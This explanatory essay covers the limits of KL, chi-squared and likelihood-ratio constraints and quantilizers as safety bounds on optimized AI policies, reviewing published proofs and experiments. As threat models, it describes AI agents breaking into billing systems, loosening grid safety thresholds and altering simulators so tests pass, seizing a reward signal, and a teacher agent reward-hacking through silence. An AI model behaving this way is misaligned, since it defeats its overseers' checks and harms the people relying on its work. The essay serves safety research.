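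*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy stays within the limit and has an average score above the target. The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a very high threshold t and raising the probability of scoring above it to a small value, roughly proportional to 1/t. The average score rises because a huge score times a small probability is still large. The KL divergence is roughly that small probability times the log of the factor by which it was raised, and with a heavy tail this log grows too slowly with t to make the divergence large.

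For example, suppose the reference exceeds any score t with probability 1/t², which gives it an average score of 2. The next table shows policies that exceed t with probability 1/√t and otherwise imitate the reference.

| Threshold t | How often the new policy exceeds it | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | about 2,000 | 0.02 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 32,000 | about 63,000 | 0.00095 |
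| 1 trillion | 1 in a million | about 2 million | 0.00004 |

The score rises while the policy gets closer to the reference. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that an objective with a KL penalty then has no maximum. The formula for π* doesn't apply either, because Z is infinite. A quantilizer that kept the top 1 in 22,026 would average only about 297 on these scores, because it can't make the extreme ones more than 22,026 times as likely as they are under the reference.

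A limit on KL divergence does bound how much a policy can raise its average score when the score has light tails under the reference policy. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the maximum gain at a given KL divergence depends on those tails. If the score is normally distributed, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the reference can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations, which is 4.5 for 10 nats and 0.04 for 0.00095 nats.

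Kwa and colleagues write the proxy score as true value, meaning what people actually want, plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail and true value has a light one, average true value returns to the reference's level as the KL divergence shrinks to zero. The policy has an enormous proxy score but is no more useful than the reference. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but it means only that the optimization achieved nothing. Real harm would require a further assumption, such as that the rare extreme outputs do large hidden damage.

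More encouragingly, they also prove that weakening the penalty raises true value without limit if true value has no upper limit, true value and error are independent, and both have light tails.

Selecting by rank doesn't fully solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues study a system that, like a quantilizer, samples from the reference's outputs that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, raising the threshold eventually brings average true value back to the reference's. A quantilizer with a very small q would then achieve almost no more true value on average than the reference, although its cap on hidden cost would still hold.

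These proofs show that bad policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalized training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, in which case true value could improve. They are more worried about training with a fixed KL target, where a system that already scores highly can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme, and stay at the target by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

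They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores and found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own texts, but the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that produced this string 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and would gain about 0.02 in average score. So these reward models don't seem to allow a large gain in score for a small KL divergence, as in the proof. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and both models are small and old by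 current standards.

Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under heavy optimization. If reward models have light tails, the most likely explanation, according to Kwa and colleagues, is that errors depend on true value. They describe a proxy that is correct on average at every level of true value but makes large errors only on middling outputs. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling outputs that the proxy overrates. An unbiased proxy with light-tailed errors can therefore still lead a strong optimizer to the wrong outputs, and this seems a more realistic worry than independent errors with heavy tails.

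Developers can remove heavy tails by clipping the score at some maximum. This is harmless when extreme scores are meaningless, but a trading system with clipped profits would have no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Chi-squared limits

Chi-squared divergence, the new policy's average likelihood ratio minus 1, supports a guarantee that KL divergence doesn't. A policy with a chi-squared divergence of χ² from the reference can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times that quantity's standard deviation under the reference. This holds even for heavy-tailed quantities, as long as the standard deviation is finite.

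The main theorem of *Correlated Proxies* applies this to the error in a proxy. Let κ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and measure each gain over the reference in standard deviations. Then:

true gain ≥ (1/κ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − κ²) · χ²)]

The proxy is the sum of a part that tracks the true reward and a leftover part uncorrelated with it. The square root is the most that the leftover part can contribute to the proxy gain, so any gain beyond that must come from the part that tracks the true reward. For example, with a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the leftover part can contribute at most 0.6. If the proxy has risen by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward has risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. A developer who knows the correlation can therefore check, without measuring the true reward, whether a policy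 beats the reference, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists.

By the same reasoning, the new probability of a single event is at most p + √(χ² · p · (1 − p)). The table below compares three limits, each set to the smallest value that allows a quantilizer that keeps the top 1 in 22,026.

| Reference probability | KL budget of 10 nats | Chi-squared limit of 22,025 | Likelihood-ratio cap of 22,026 |
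|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |
| One in a billion | 52% | 0.47% | 0.0022% |
| One in a trillion | 39% | 0.015% | 0.0000022% |

If an event becomes a million times rarer under the reference policy, the maximum probability allowed for it under the optimized policy falls by a factor of a million with the cap, a thousand with the chi-squared limit, and only about two with the KL budget.

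*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about training on a fixed set of human preferences. It proves that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in what it learned from the data, and that a chi-squared penalty gives a guarantee even when the data cover many possible answers poorly. A tight chi-squared limit always implies a tight KL limit, but the reverse isn't true.

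*Correlated Proxies* reports experiments on five tasks. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, and an unrestricted system raised it by blocking the on-ramps so cars already on the highway could move freely. In the glucose task, a system gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy put too much weight on saving money. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. "Actions" means the limit compared only the choices the two policies made in each situation. "Visits" means it also compared how often they reached each situation.

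| Task | Reference | No limit | KL, actions | KL, visits | Chi-squared, visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

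Any of these limits was far better than none, but the evidence that chi-squared works better than KL is more mixed. In the glucose task, nearly all the improvement came from comparing visits rather than actions, because a system that gave slightly less insulin each time could stay close to the reference in its actions and still push patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Switching from KL to chi-squared added little there, and made a large difference only in the tomato task, a small grid world. For the chatbot, where comparing actions and comparing visits amount to the same thing, chi-squared's gain of 0.13 was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The researchers also used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer with only a proxy couldn't do.

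Tighter limits also restrict good events, because the arithmetic in the table of event probabilities applies equally to them. If the reference solves a hard problem once in a billion attempts, a policy with a budget of 10 nats could solve it 52 percent of the time. Under the chi-squared limit it could succeed at most 0.47 percent of the time, and under the likelihood-ratio cap about twice in 100,000 attempts. The tighter limits are therefore useful mainly when the reference already produces good work fairly often.

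## Why does the same limit permit more harm when the reference is more capable?

Tight limits work best with a capable reference, but a capable reference can also do more harm within the same limit. A relative limit restrains how often an AI system attempts something harmful, but not how likely the attempt is to succeed or how much damage it does, and both tend to grow with capability. So a limit that kept harm negligible with a weak reference can permit a lot of harm with a strong one, even if the strong one attempts it no more often.

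### Attempts, successes and damage

Suppose one way to cut the computing bill is to break into the supplier's billing system. The reference policy's expected hidden cost from this plan is a product of three numbers:

expected cost = a × s × d

Here a is the chance that the reference attempts the plan, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the damage a successful attempt does. If there are several harmful plans, their products are summed.

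The AI developer Anthropic splits risk in much the same way. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) notes that a model must both attempt a harmful action and succeed at it, and estimates the two separately. The company's August 2026 risk report multiplies the probability of a misaligned act by its expected harm and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls this an accounting identity and doubts that it is a useful way to think, since nobody knows how to measure the terms. That is a fair objection to using the product as an estimate, but the product still shows which term a relative limit acts on.

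A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make the break-in at most 100 times as likely as under the reference. The chance of success depends on the system's skill and the supplier's defences, and the damage depends on what the system can reach afterwards. The next table gives invented figures for three generations of the reference model.

| Generation | Attempts | Successes per attempt | Damage (units) | Reference's expected cost | Most a 1% quantilizer may incur |
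|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.000000001 | 0.0000001 |
| Second | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Third | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 5 |

The limit and the rate of attempts stay the same, but the reference's expected harm rises by a factor of 50 million, because success becomes 50,000 times likelier and the damage from each success grows 1,000 times. The 1/q bound still holds for every generation, but it is a multiple of that much larger expected harm.

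To cancel the rise, attempts would have to become 50 million times rarer, falling to one in 500 billion trials. That would be very hard to confirm, because the statistical rule used earlier would require about 1.5 trillion trials without an attempt.

Shrinking the gap between the quantilizer and its reference can't cancel the rise either. Copying the third generation exactly causes 0.05 units of harm, which is 500,000 times what the quantilizer could cause with the first. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They study systems that draw several outputs, discard those that a safety model flags, and choose among the rest by score. The chi-squared bound from the previous section limits how much selection can favour unsafe outputs that the safety model misses, but it can't remove them. If they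 make up 1 percent of the filtered reference's outputs, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 from that reference could produce them about 11 percent of the time. With no divergence, the figure is still 1 percent. The theorem also classes every output as either safe or unsafe, so the same 1 percent could consist of bad advice from a weak model or working break-ins from a strong one.

A KL budget would permit much more harm here. The 1 percent quantilizer has a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats, but a budget of that size would also allow policies that attempt the break-in 57 percent of the time. With the third generation as the reference, the expected harm from such a policy would be 287 units, compared with 5 for the quantilizer.

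### Why weak references are safe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a formal argument that success and damage should start out small. It considers policies that contain no information about the environment or about what people want, such as a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal would be much more dangerous, because it would know how to rearrange the world.

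They give a more practical example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, but a competent one rewarded for reducing outages could cause a catastrophe. It might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns and loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alter the simulator so that the software still passed its tests.

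Marklund and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty can make a limited agent useful. However little information a proxy is allowed to carry about the true reward, there is some proxy and penalty strength with which the agent does better on average than the best uninformed policy. This requires that some of the best uninformed policies do better than others in the actual environment. But the penalty in this theorem measures departure from uninformed policies. They interpret staying near a base policy as limiting what an agent learns about its environment, and cite the practice of keeping language models near their pretrained versions. It is hard to see how this interpretation applies to language models, because a pretrained model already contains a great deal of knowledge about software, security and people, and staying close to it doesn't remove that knowledge.

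### Strong plans need less selection

So far, we have assumed that an attempt succeeds or fails by luck, but success often depends on which plan the system writes. Suppose the second generation's break-ins succeed one time in 100 because one in 100 of its plans is sound. The reference then produces a sound plan with probability one in a million, and if sound plans score higher than botched ones, optimization will favour them.

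As the reference improves, it produces sound plans more often, so selecting one takes less optimization. If the reference produces an output with probability p, a policy that always produces that output has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the reference. The table applies this formula to the three generations and compares a KL budget of 10 nats with a likelihood-ratio cap of e^10, or about 22,026.

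| Generation | Reference probability of a sound break-in | Nats needed to make it certain | Highest probability with 10 nats | Highest probability with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 52% | 0.0022% |
| Second | 1 in a million | 13.8 | 76% | 2.2% |
| Third | 1 in 20,000 | 9.9 | 100% | 100% |

With the third generation, the cap loses its advantage over the KL budget, because the probability it multiplies is no longer tiny. Both limits let the system break in successfully every time.

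Best-of-n behaves similarly, because the number of draws needed to find a plan is roughly one divided by its probability. Wachi and colleagues give the example of unsafe outputs that pass the safety filter and outscore every safe output. If these make up 1 percent of the reference's outputs, the system returns one at least 63 percent of the time with 100 draws and 99 percent with 500. If a better reference produced them ten times as often, a tenth as many draws would have the same effect.

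### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with very little output?

The same effect can be expressed in bits. According to one argument, a quantilizer is about as powerful as a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. With q = 0.01 that is 6.6 bits, and with q at one in a million it is 20. The argument has two halves:

1. Suppose the optimizer's best strategy takes n bits to write down. If the reference chooses strategies by choosing bits at random, it picks this one with a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ. A quantilizer with q at about that level will therefore do at least as well.
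2. Now use a fixed pseudorandom number generator to list strategies drawn from the reference. About one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the top 1/2ⁿ of strategies, so one should turn up within a few times 2ⁿ entries. Its position in the list takes about n bits to state. An optimizer with slightly more than n bits can therefore match the quantilizer by giving the position.

If this is right, anyone who thinks that restricting a superintelligent system's output is poor protection should think the same of quantilizing.

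The equivalence holds only up to a constant number of bits, which cover things like describing the number generator. An extra 20 bits corresponds to making q a million times smaller, so the argument supports few conclusions about a mild quantilizer, such as one with q = 0.01.

The more serious problem is the assumption that strategies with short descriptions are likely under the reference. This is roughly true of a reference that types at random, but an administrator almost never deletes the backups, even though one short command would do it. A perfect optimizer with a few dozen bits could send that command, while a quantilizer based on the administrator's behaviour rarely would.

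The assumption also fails in the other direction, because competent behaviour can be common under a good reference even if specifying it from scratch takes an enormous number of bits. Nearly all random motor signals would make a coffee-making robot twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer over random signals would need an extremely small q to make any coffee. If people instead operate the robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time, a quantilizer that imitates the top 25 percent of their attempts should do better than they do, and it uses only two bits of selection.

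The argument therefore has to account for the reference. An optimizer with 6.6 bits of selection can pick one of about 100 samples of what the reference might do. If administrators wrote the samples, the result is the best of 100 administrators' plans, but if a model with expert knowledge of the supplier's software wrote them, the same 6.6 bits yield the best of 100 expert plans. The number of bits measures what the optimizer adds and leaves out what the reference supplies.

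### Selecting capable people from a model

Jermyn (2022) applies this trade-off to language models in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. A developer could ask a model to describe how a good person would accomplish some task, draw several answers and keep the best. With one draw, the result is about as safe and as capable as a random good person, who is very unlikely to take over the world and very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. The developer could get a more capable result by asking for an extremely capable person or by drawing more answers.

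Jermyn sees two dangers in this. One is that the model simulates increasingly powerful people, who are ever further from behaviour anyone has reason to trust. For example, it might play a brilliant biologist whose well-meant invention makes pandemics easier to engineer. The other is that unlikely samples may not resemble people at all. The model might give its best answer by playing a deceptive AI that pretends to be a good and very capable biologist.

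Of the three factors, simulating a more powerful person raises success and damage, while simulating a deceptive AI raises the rate of attempts. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to about the extent that it is more powerful. Quantilizing also takes a lot of compute, since the number of draws grows exponentially with the bits of selection. Jermyn therefore expects developers to get more from training bigger models for longer than from quantilizing. This seems right, but it means most of the added power would come from the reference, where a relative limit doesn't restrain it.

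One commenter replies that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other kinds of agent when the training distribution is safe and the task requires little filtering. They were never meant to make generative models safer. The commenter expects the statistical trade-off between filtering and safety to matter less than the risk that the training distribution was already unsafe. The trade-off might also be avoidable, for instance by training a second model on the filtered outputs. In the three-generation example, the reply is correct about the first generation but helps little with the third, whose ordinary behaviour already carries most of the risk.

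Another commenter says the safety guarantee requires a bound on the hidden harm each action can do, and Jermyn doubts that useful bounds exist. Taylor's theorem requires only that the reference's average harm be finite. In practice, though, a bound is needed, because nobody can estimate that average from a record with no observed harm if one rare action could do unlimited damage.

Another suggestion is to improve the reference gradually. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes an agent that first imitates people, then also trains on its own attempts, always aiming for, say, the 95th percentile of past scores. This target rises as the agent improves. New behaviour should take many rounds to become common, which would give people time to notice deception and penalize it. But the post warns that after long enough, deception could look both normal and high-scoring to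 the agent. Jermyn doesn't find gradual change very reassuring, because there may be a continuous path from an average person to a very dangerous model.

### Why a better reference might be safer

The three-generation example held the rate of attempts constant, which favours the pessimistic conclusion. There are good reasons to expect the rate to fall. A more capable model understands better what its users want, so it will less often do harm through misunderstanding, and it makes fewer plain mistakes. Developers can also train it to recognize harmful plans that a weaker model would have stumbled into.

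A developer also needs less selection to get the same result from a better reference. If a weak model writes a good plan once in 10,000 attempts, the developer has to optimize hard to get one. A model that writes a good plan half the time requires little selection, which creates much less pressure towards plans that exploit flaws in the proxy.

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected organizations in April 2026, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released, and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but can put clients in more danger because they hire him for harder climbs. The model's reckless actions were unusually rare, but they tended to have worse consequences than those of earlier models. Anthropic attributed the added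 risk to greater capability and wider use, since tests showed that the model's inclinations had improved.

These are a developer's judgments about a deployed model and don't test a relative limit, but they are decent evidence that attempts can fall while total risk rises. Attempts don't have to fall with every generation, either. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour.

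### The same limit or the same usefulness?

The optimistic and pessimistic arguments partly concern different comparisons. With a better reference, a developer could keep the same limit and get more capable behaviour, or keep the same standard of work and use less selection to reach it.

Let g be the chance that a single output from the reference is good enough for the task. If the proxy ranks the good outputs highest, a quantilizer with q = g always produces a good one. Its expected hidden cost is at most 1/g times the reference's.

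Suppose the first generation writes a good enough plan once in 10,000 attempts, the second once in 100, and the third half the time. Suppose also that each can cause an accident that does 1 unit of harm, and that the chance of this falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 and then to 1 in 10 million. The table adds these accidents to the break-ins from the earlier example.

| Generation | Reference's cost from accidents | Reference's cost from break-ins | Most allowed with the same limit (q = 0.01) | Most allowed with the same usefulness (q = g) |
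|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0001 | 0.000000001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Second | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Third | 0.0000001 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.1 |

Under the same limit, the permitted harm falls to a fifth of its original level after the first upgrade and then rises 2,500-fold. A developer who had seen only the first upgrade would have good evidence that better references are safer, because accidents were the main danger and were falling. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q can seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Improving the reference while q stays fixed can also seem to help until such a failure.

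When the two are equally useful, the third generation is safer than the first because its permitted harm is 0.1 units instead of 1. The weak reference needed so much selection that the quantilizer might have caused an accident every time.

With the same likelihood-ratio cap, the permitted harm from a plan rises if success multiplied by damage (s × d) grows faster than attempts (a) fall. With the same usefulness, it rises only if a × s × d grows faster than g, the frequency of good enough work. For the break-in, the reduced need for selection offsets a factor of 5,000, so attempts would have to become 10,000 times rarer to cancel the remaining rise, instead of 50 million times rarer with the same cap.

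This relief ends once the reference does the task reliably, because g can't exceed 1. If a fourth generation attempted the break-in just as often, always succeeded and did ten times the third generation's damage, its expected harm would be 1 unit even with no selection. After that, only rarer attempts or a limit on damage could keep the expected harm from growing.

A more capable reference lets the developer set a smaller KL budget, but the smaller budget can still permit more harm. Always delivering a good enough plan requires 9.2 nats with the first generation and 0.69 with the third. A budget of 0.69 nats still permits some policies to attempt the break-in 11 percent of the time, for an expected harm of about 57 units, while the first generation's accidents could do at most 1 unit of harm. Under a KL budget, then, the third generation is the more dangerous reference in this example, even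 when the developer wants no better work than before.

Developers are also unlikely to hold usefulness constant for long, because people will give a more capable system harder tasks and more access. For a harder task, g is small again, so the developer has to select strongly again, now from a reference whose harmful plans are much more likely to work.

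## What changes when the reference is a learned imitation of people?

A policy can stay close to a model that imitates people without staying close to the people. A firm that trusts its administrators can measure how far an AI system departs from a model trained on their records, but not how far it departs from the administrators themselves. Cohen and colleagues prove that, because of this difference, a KL budget may do little to restrain a capable system, and that collecting more records barely helps.

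### Close to the imitator, far from the people

The backup example illustrates the paper's first proof. Suppose the administrators never delete the backups, but the imitator gives deletion a probability of one in 1,000. The administrators' KL divergence from the imitator is ln(1/0.999), or about 0.001 nats, so the imitator is very accurate by this measure. If the new policy is an exact copy of the imitator, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the administrators is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do.

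Limiting a new policy's KL divergence from a model that imitates people doesn't ensure that the policy's divergence from the people themselves is small, which is what safety requires. Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so two towns that are each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. KL divergence doesn't obey it, and also depends on direction. Imitation training makes the people's divergence from the model small. It heavily penalizes the model for giving a low probability to something people did, but hardly penalizes it for giving a little probability to something they never do.

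Optimization can amplify the imitator's errors. Suppose the imitator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting the backups, which no human administrator would do. Making the deletion certain takes a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats. A likelihood-ratio cap has the same weakness, since a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could delete the backups 10 percent of the time.

### How a Bayesian imitator predicts

A better imitator would presumably make smaller errors. To find out how small they can get, Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator that reasons by Bayes' rule. Each of its hypotheses about the demonstrators is a program that assigns a probability to every action in every situation, and each starts with some weight. Whenever a demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its prediction is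 the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

For example, suppose the imitator gives equal weight to two hypotheses: the administrator begins with the idle machines on 80 percent of mornings, or on 40 percent. It therefore predicts a 60 percent chance that the administrator will begin with them today. If that happens, the weights become two thirds and one third, and the prediction for tomorrow rises to 67 percent.

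Hypotheses with shorter descriptions start with more weight. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its starting weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. When the list contains every computable hypothesis, this scheme is called Solomonoff induction, after Ray Solomonoff, who developed it in the 1960s. It formalises Occam's razor, but no computer can carry it out exactly. The Kolmogorov complexity of something, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

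### After something unprecedented happens

One hypothesis about the administrators is that they are always careful. Another is that they are careful until the first invoice in a foreign currency arrives, and after that do whatever lowers the bill most. If every invoice so far has been in dollars, both hypotheses have made identical predictions, so the second has less weight only because its program is longer.

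The main theorem generalizes this example. Let ξ be the imitator, U the goal the system pursues, and E an event that has just happened for the first time. Pick any target score below the best that the Bayesian predictor considers achievable. Then some policy π beats the target, and its divergence from the imitator in bits satisfies:

KL(π‖ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d

Here s is a number that tells a search program when it has found a good enough policy, and d is a constant that covers the code for the search. The proof has four steps:

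1. Take any hypothesis about the demonstrators and build a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until E happens, and then predicts the actions of the high-scoring policy π.
2. The twin's program is longer by at most the four terms on the right, which add up to Δ bits. Its starting weight is therefore at least 1/2^Δ of the original's.
3. Until E happens, the twin and the original predict the same things, so the ratio of their weights stays the same however much data arrives.
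4. Every hypothesis has a twin, so together the twins hold at least 1/2^Δ of the imitator's total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of π's actions at least 1/2^Δ of the probability that π gives it, and the log ratio is at most Δ bits.

The right side of the bound doesn't depend on how the demonstrators behaved or on how long the task continues after E. If Δ is 20 bits, π diverges from the imitator by at most 13.9 nats, even if the demonstrators would never have acted as π does. The system can also copy the imitator until something new happens, which uses none of the divergence it is allowed.

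The theorem shows that a policy can score highly while diverging little from the reference, but such policies are dangerous only under a further assumption. Cohen and colleagues consider a system that adds up its future rewards, in a world where the only way to keep rewards near the maximum permanently is to seize control of the reward signal and stop people from interfering. A program that adds up rewards is very short, so K(U) is tiny.

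It is less clear how little KL divergence these policies need in practice. The paper calls d small, since it covers a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But if those take 100 characters of ordinary code, d is about 800 bits, or 555 nats, so the theorem doesn't show that a limit of 10 nats would fail. The theorem is more worrying for long-running agents, because at the 0.4 nats per token that Ziegler and colleagues allowed their story-writing model, an agent would reach 555 nats in about 1,400 tokens.

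A tight likelihood-ratio cap helps here. If the imitator gives the twins a weight of exactly one in 2^20, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 follows them at most about once in 10,000 times, while a KL limit of the same size, 4.6 nats, lets a policy follow them up to 38 percent of the time. Some other measures of distance are worse than KL, such as total variation, which counts how much probability moves regardless of how unlikely an action was before. The paper proves that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximize the score, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people.

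### Why more data barely raises the safe budget

More records make the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but they affect the theorem's bound mainly by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Once foreign invoices have become routine, for example, a twin needs a different trigger. The safe budget therefore grows only as fast as the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen.

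This growth is extremely slow. The event "It is now step T" happens exactly once, and its complexity is about that of the number T. Some huge numbers have short descriptions. After a billion steps, step 10^12 is still to come, and after that, step 10^100. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the amount of data and the logarithm of that logarithm.

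A real system can't run for 10^100 steps, so more data may help somewhat more than the proof suggests. But simple new events keep happening in ordinary life. The paper's example is self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### A teacher that stopped talking

To test whether anything similar happens in a real model, one experiment trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The reference was Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, which also wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a separate classifier scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

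The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty on divergence, but couldn't get it to work. Once the agent found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and with a larger penalty it never learned much. They instead built a network that couldn't exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole episode and that set how much of the remaining budget to use on each token. They ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it got much less reward than the others.

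With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student usually stayed silent in response, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so the teacher could collect many of these scores in one episode, and it switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. It used most of the nats in the first few turns. After several empty turns, the reference model predicted more of them, so staying silent used almost no additional nats. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't change the spacing or reliably keep the student silent, but it used almost all of them to move in that direction and had moderate success.

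The researchers then trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The teacher gave empty replies about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track total divergence, since the average per token can fall while the behaviour gets stranger.

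They also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent and base model | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and base model | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

More optimization made the teaching worse and simpler. The researchers think this helps explain the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured under heavy optimization. They also argue that the agent's behavior moved further from people's than from the model's. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who keeps responding to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence.

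That is a guess, because nobody measured how real teachers behave. Another possible explanation is that Mixtral learned from a vast range of text, which may include blank worksheets and broken transcripts, so it may be correct to predict that a few empty turns will often be followed by more. In that case the model imitates its sources well, but the sources aren't careful teachers. Either way, a budget measured from the model wouldn't keep the agent close to a good teacher.

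The experiment does not test one step of the argument, that high-scoring policies are simple because they score highly. Silence is simple and probably earned close to the maximum reward, but it would be just as simple if it earned nothing. The experiment does support the other steps. The imitator gave some probability to behaviour that people would avoid, that probability was higher when the behaviour was simple, and reinforcement learning exploited this.

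### Do trained networks resemble the ideal predictor?

One objection is that language models don't do Solomonoff induction. Training produces a single network, not a weighted list of all possible programs, and nothing guarantees that the network assigns any probability to "careful until E, then optimal". Cohen and colleagues accept that the algorithm is unrealistic, but answer that it formalizes extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about systems that reason more and more carefully. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites several recent studies suggesting that neural networks also favour simple explanations.

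The objection is stronger against some parts of the argument than others. A standard language model never gives any token zero probability, so it doesn't rule anything out, whether or not it follows Bayes' rule. But the theorem also requires that the switch use up the budget only once. Silence met this condition because any text model can continue a run of blanks. A plan to take over a reward signal has many different steps, and each would use up more of the budget unless the model had learned to predict what a skilled planner does next. Mixtral probably couldn't predict that, but a much more capable model might, and the same budget would then allow a longer and more dangerous plan.

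This is not an argument against imitation alone. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would very likely not cause human extinction. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a very poor imitation. They also reject the idea that an imitator would favor the simplicity of optimality and so take people to be optimal planners. They write that it would be a cumbersome explanation of the data to say that people act like people in most contexts and optimally in a few special ones.

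The theorem relies on such cumbersome hypotheses, but this is not a contradiction. If they have a millionth of the weight, an imitator will act on them about once in a million times. The danger arises when a second process searches for high scores and makes the rare behaviour common.

### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator, described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It ranks the hypotheses by their current weight and treats one as credible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all hypotheses ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any credible hypothesis assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person to choose.

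Here is an example with three equally weighted, credible hypotheses:

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Ordinary average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down idle machines | 60% | 50% | 50% | 53.3% | 50% |
| Move old files | 40% | 50% | 40% | 43.3% | 40% |
| Delete the backups | 0 | 0 | 10% | 3.3% | 0 |
| Ask an administrator | – | – | – | – | 10% |

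If the true description of the administrators is among the credible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the administrators. Adding bad hypotheses to the list can only lower the minimums, so the twins can't raise the probability of any action. The chance that the truth is credible at every step is at least 1 − α/w, where w is the truth's starting weight, so setting α to a hundredth of w makes that chance at least 99 percent.

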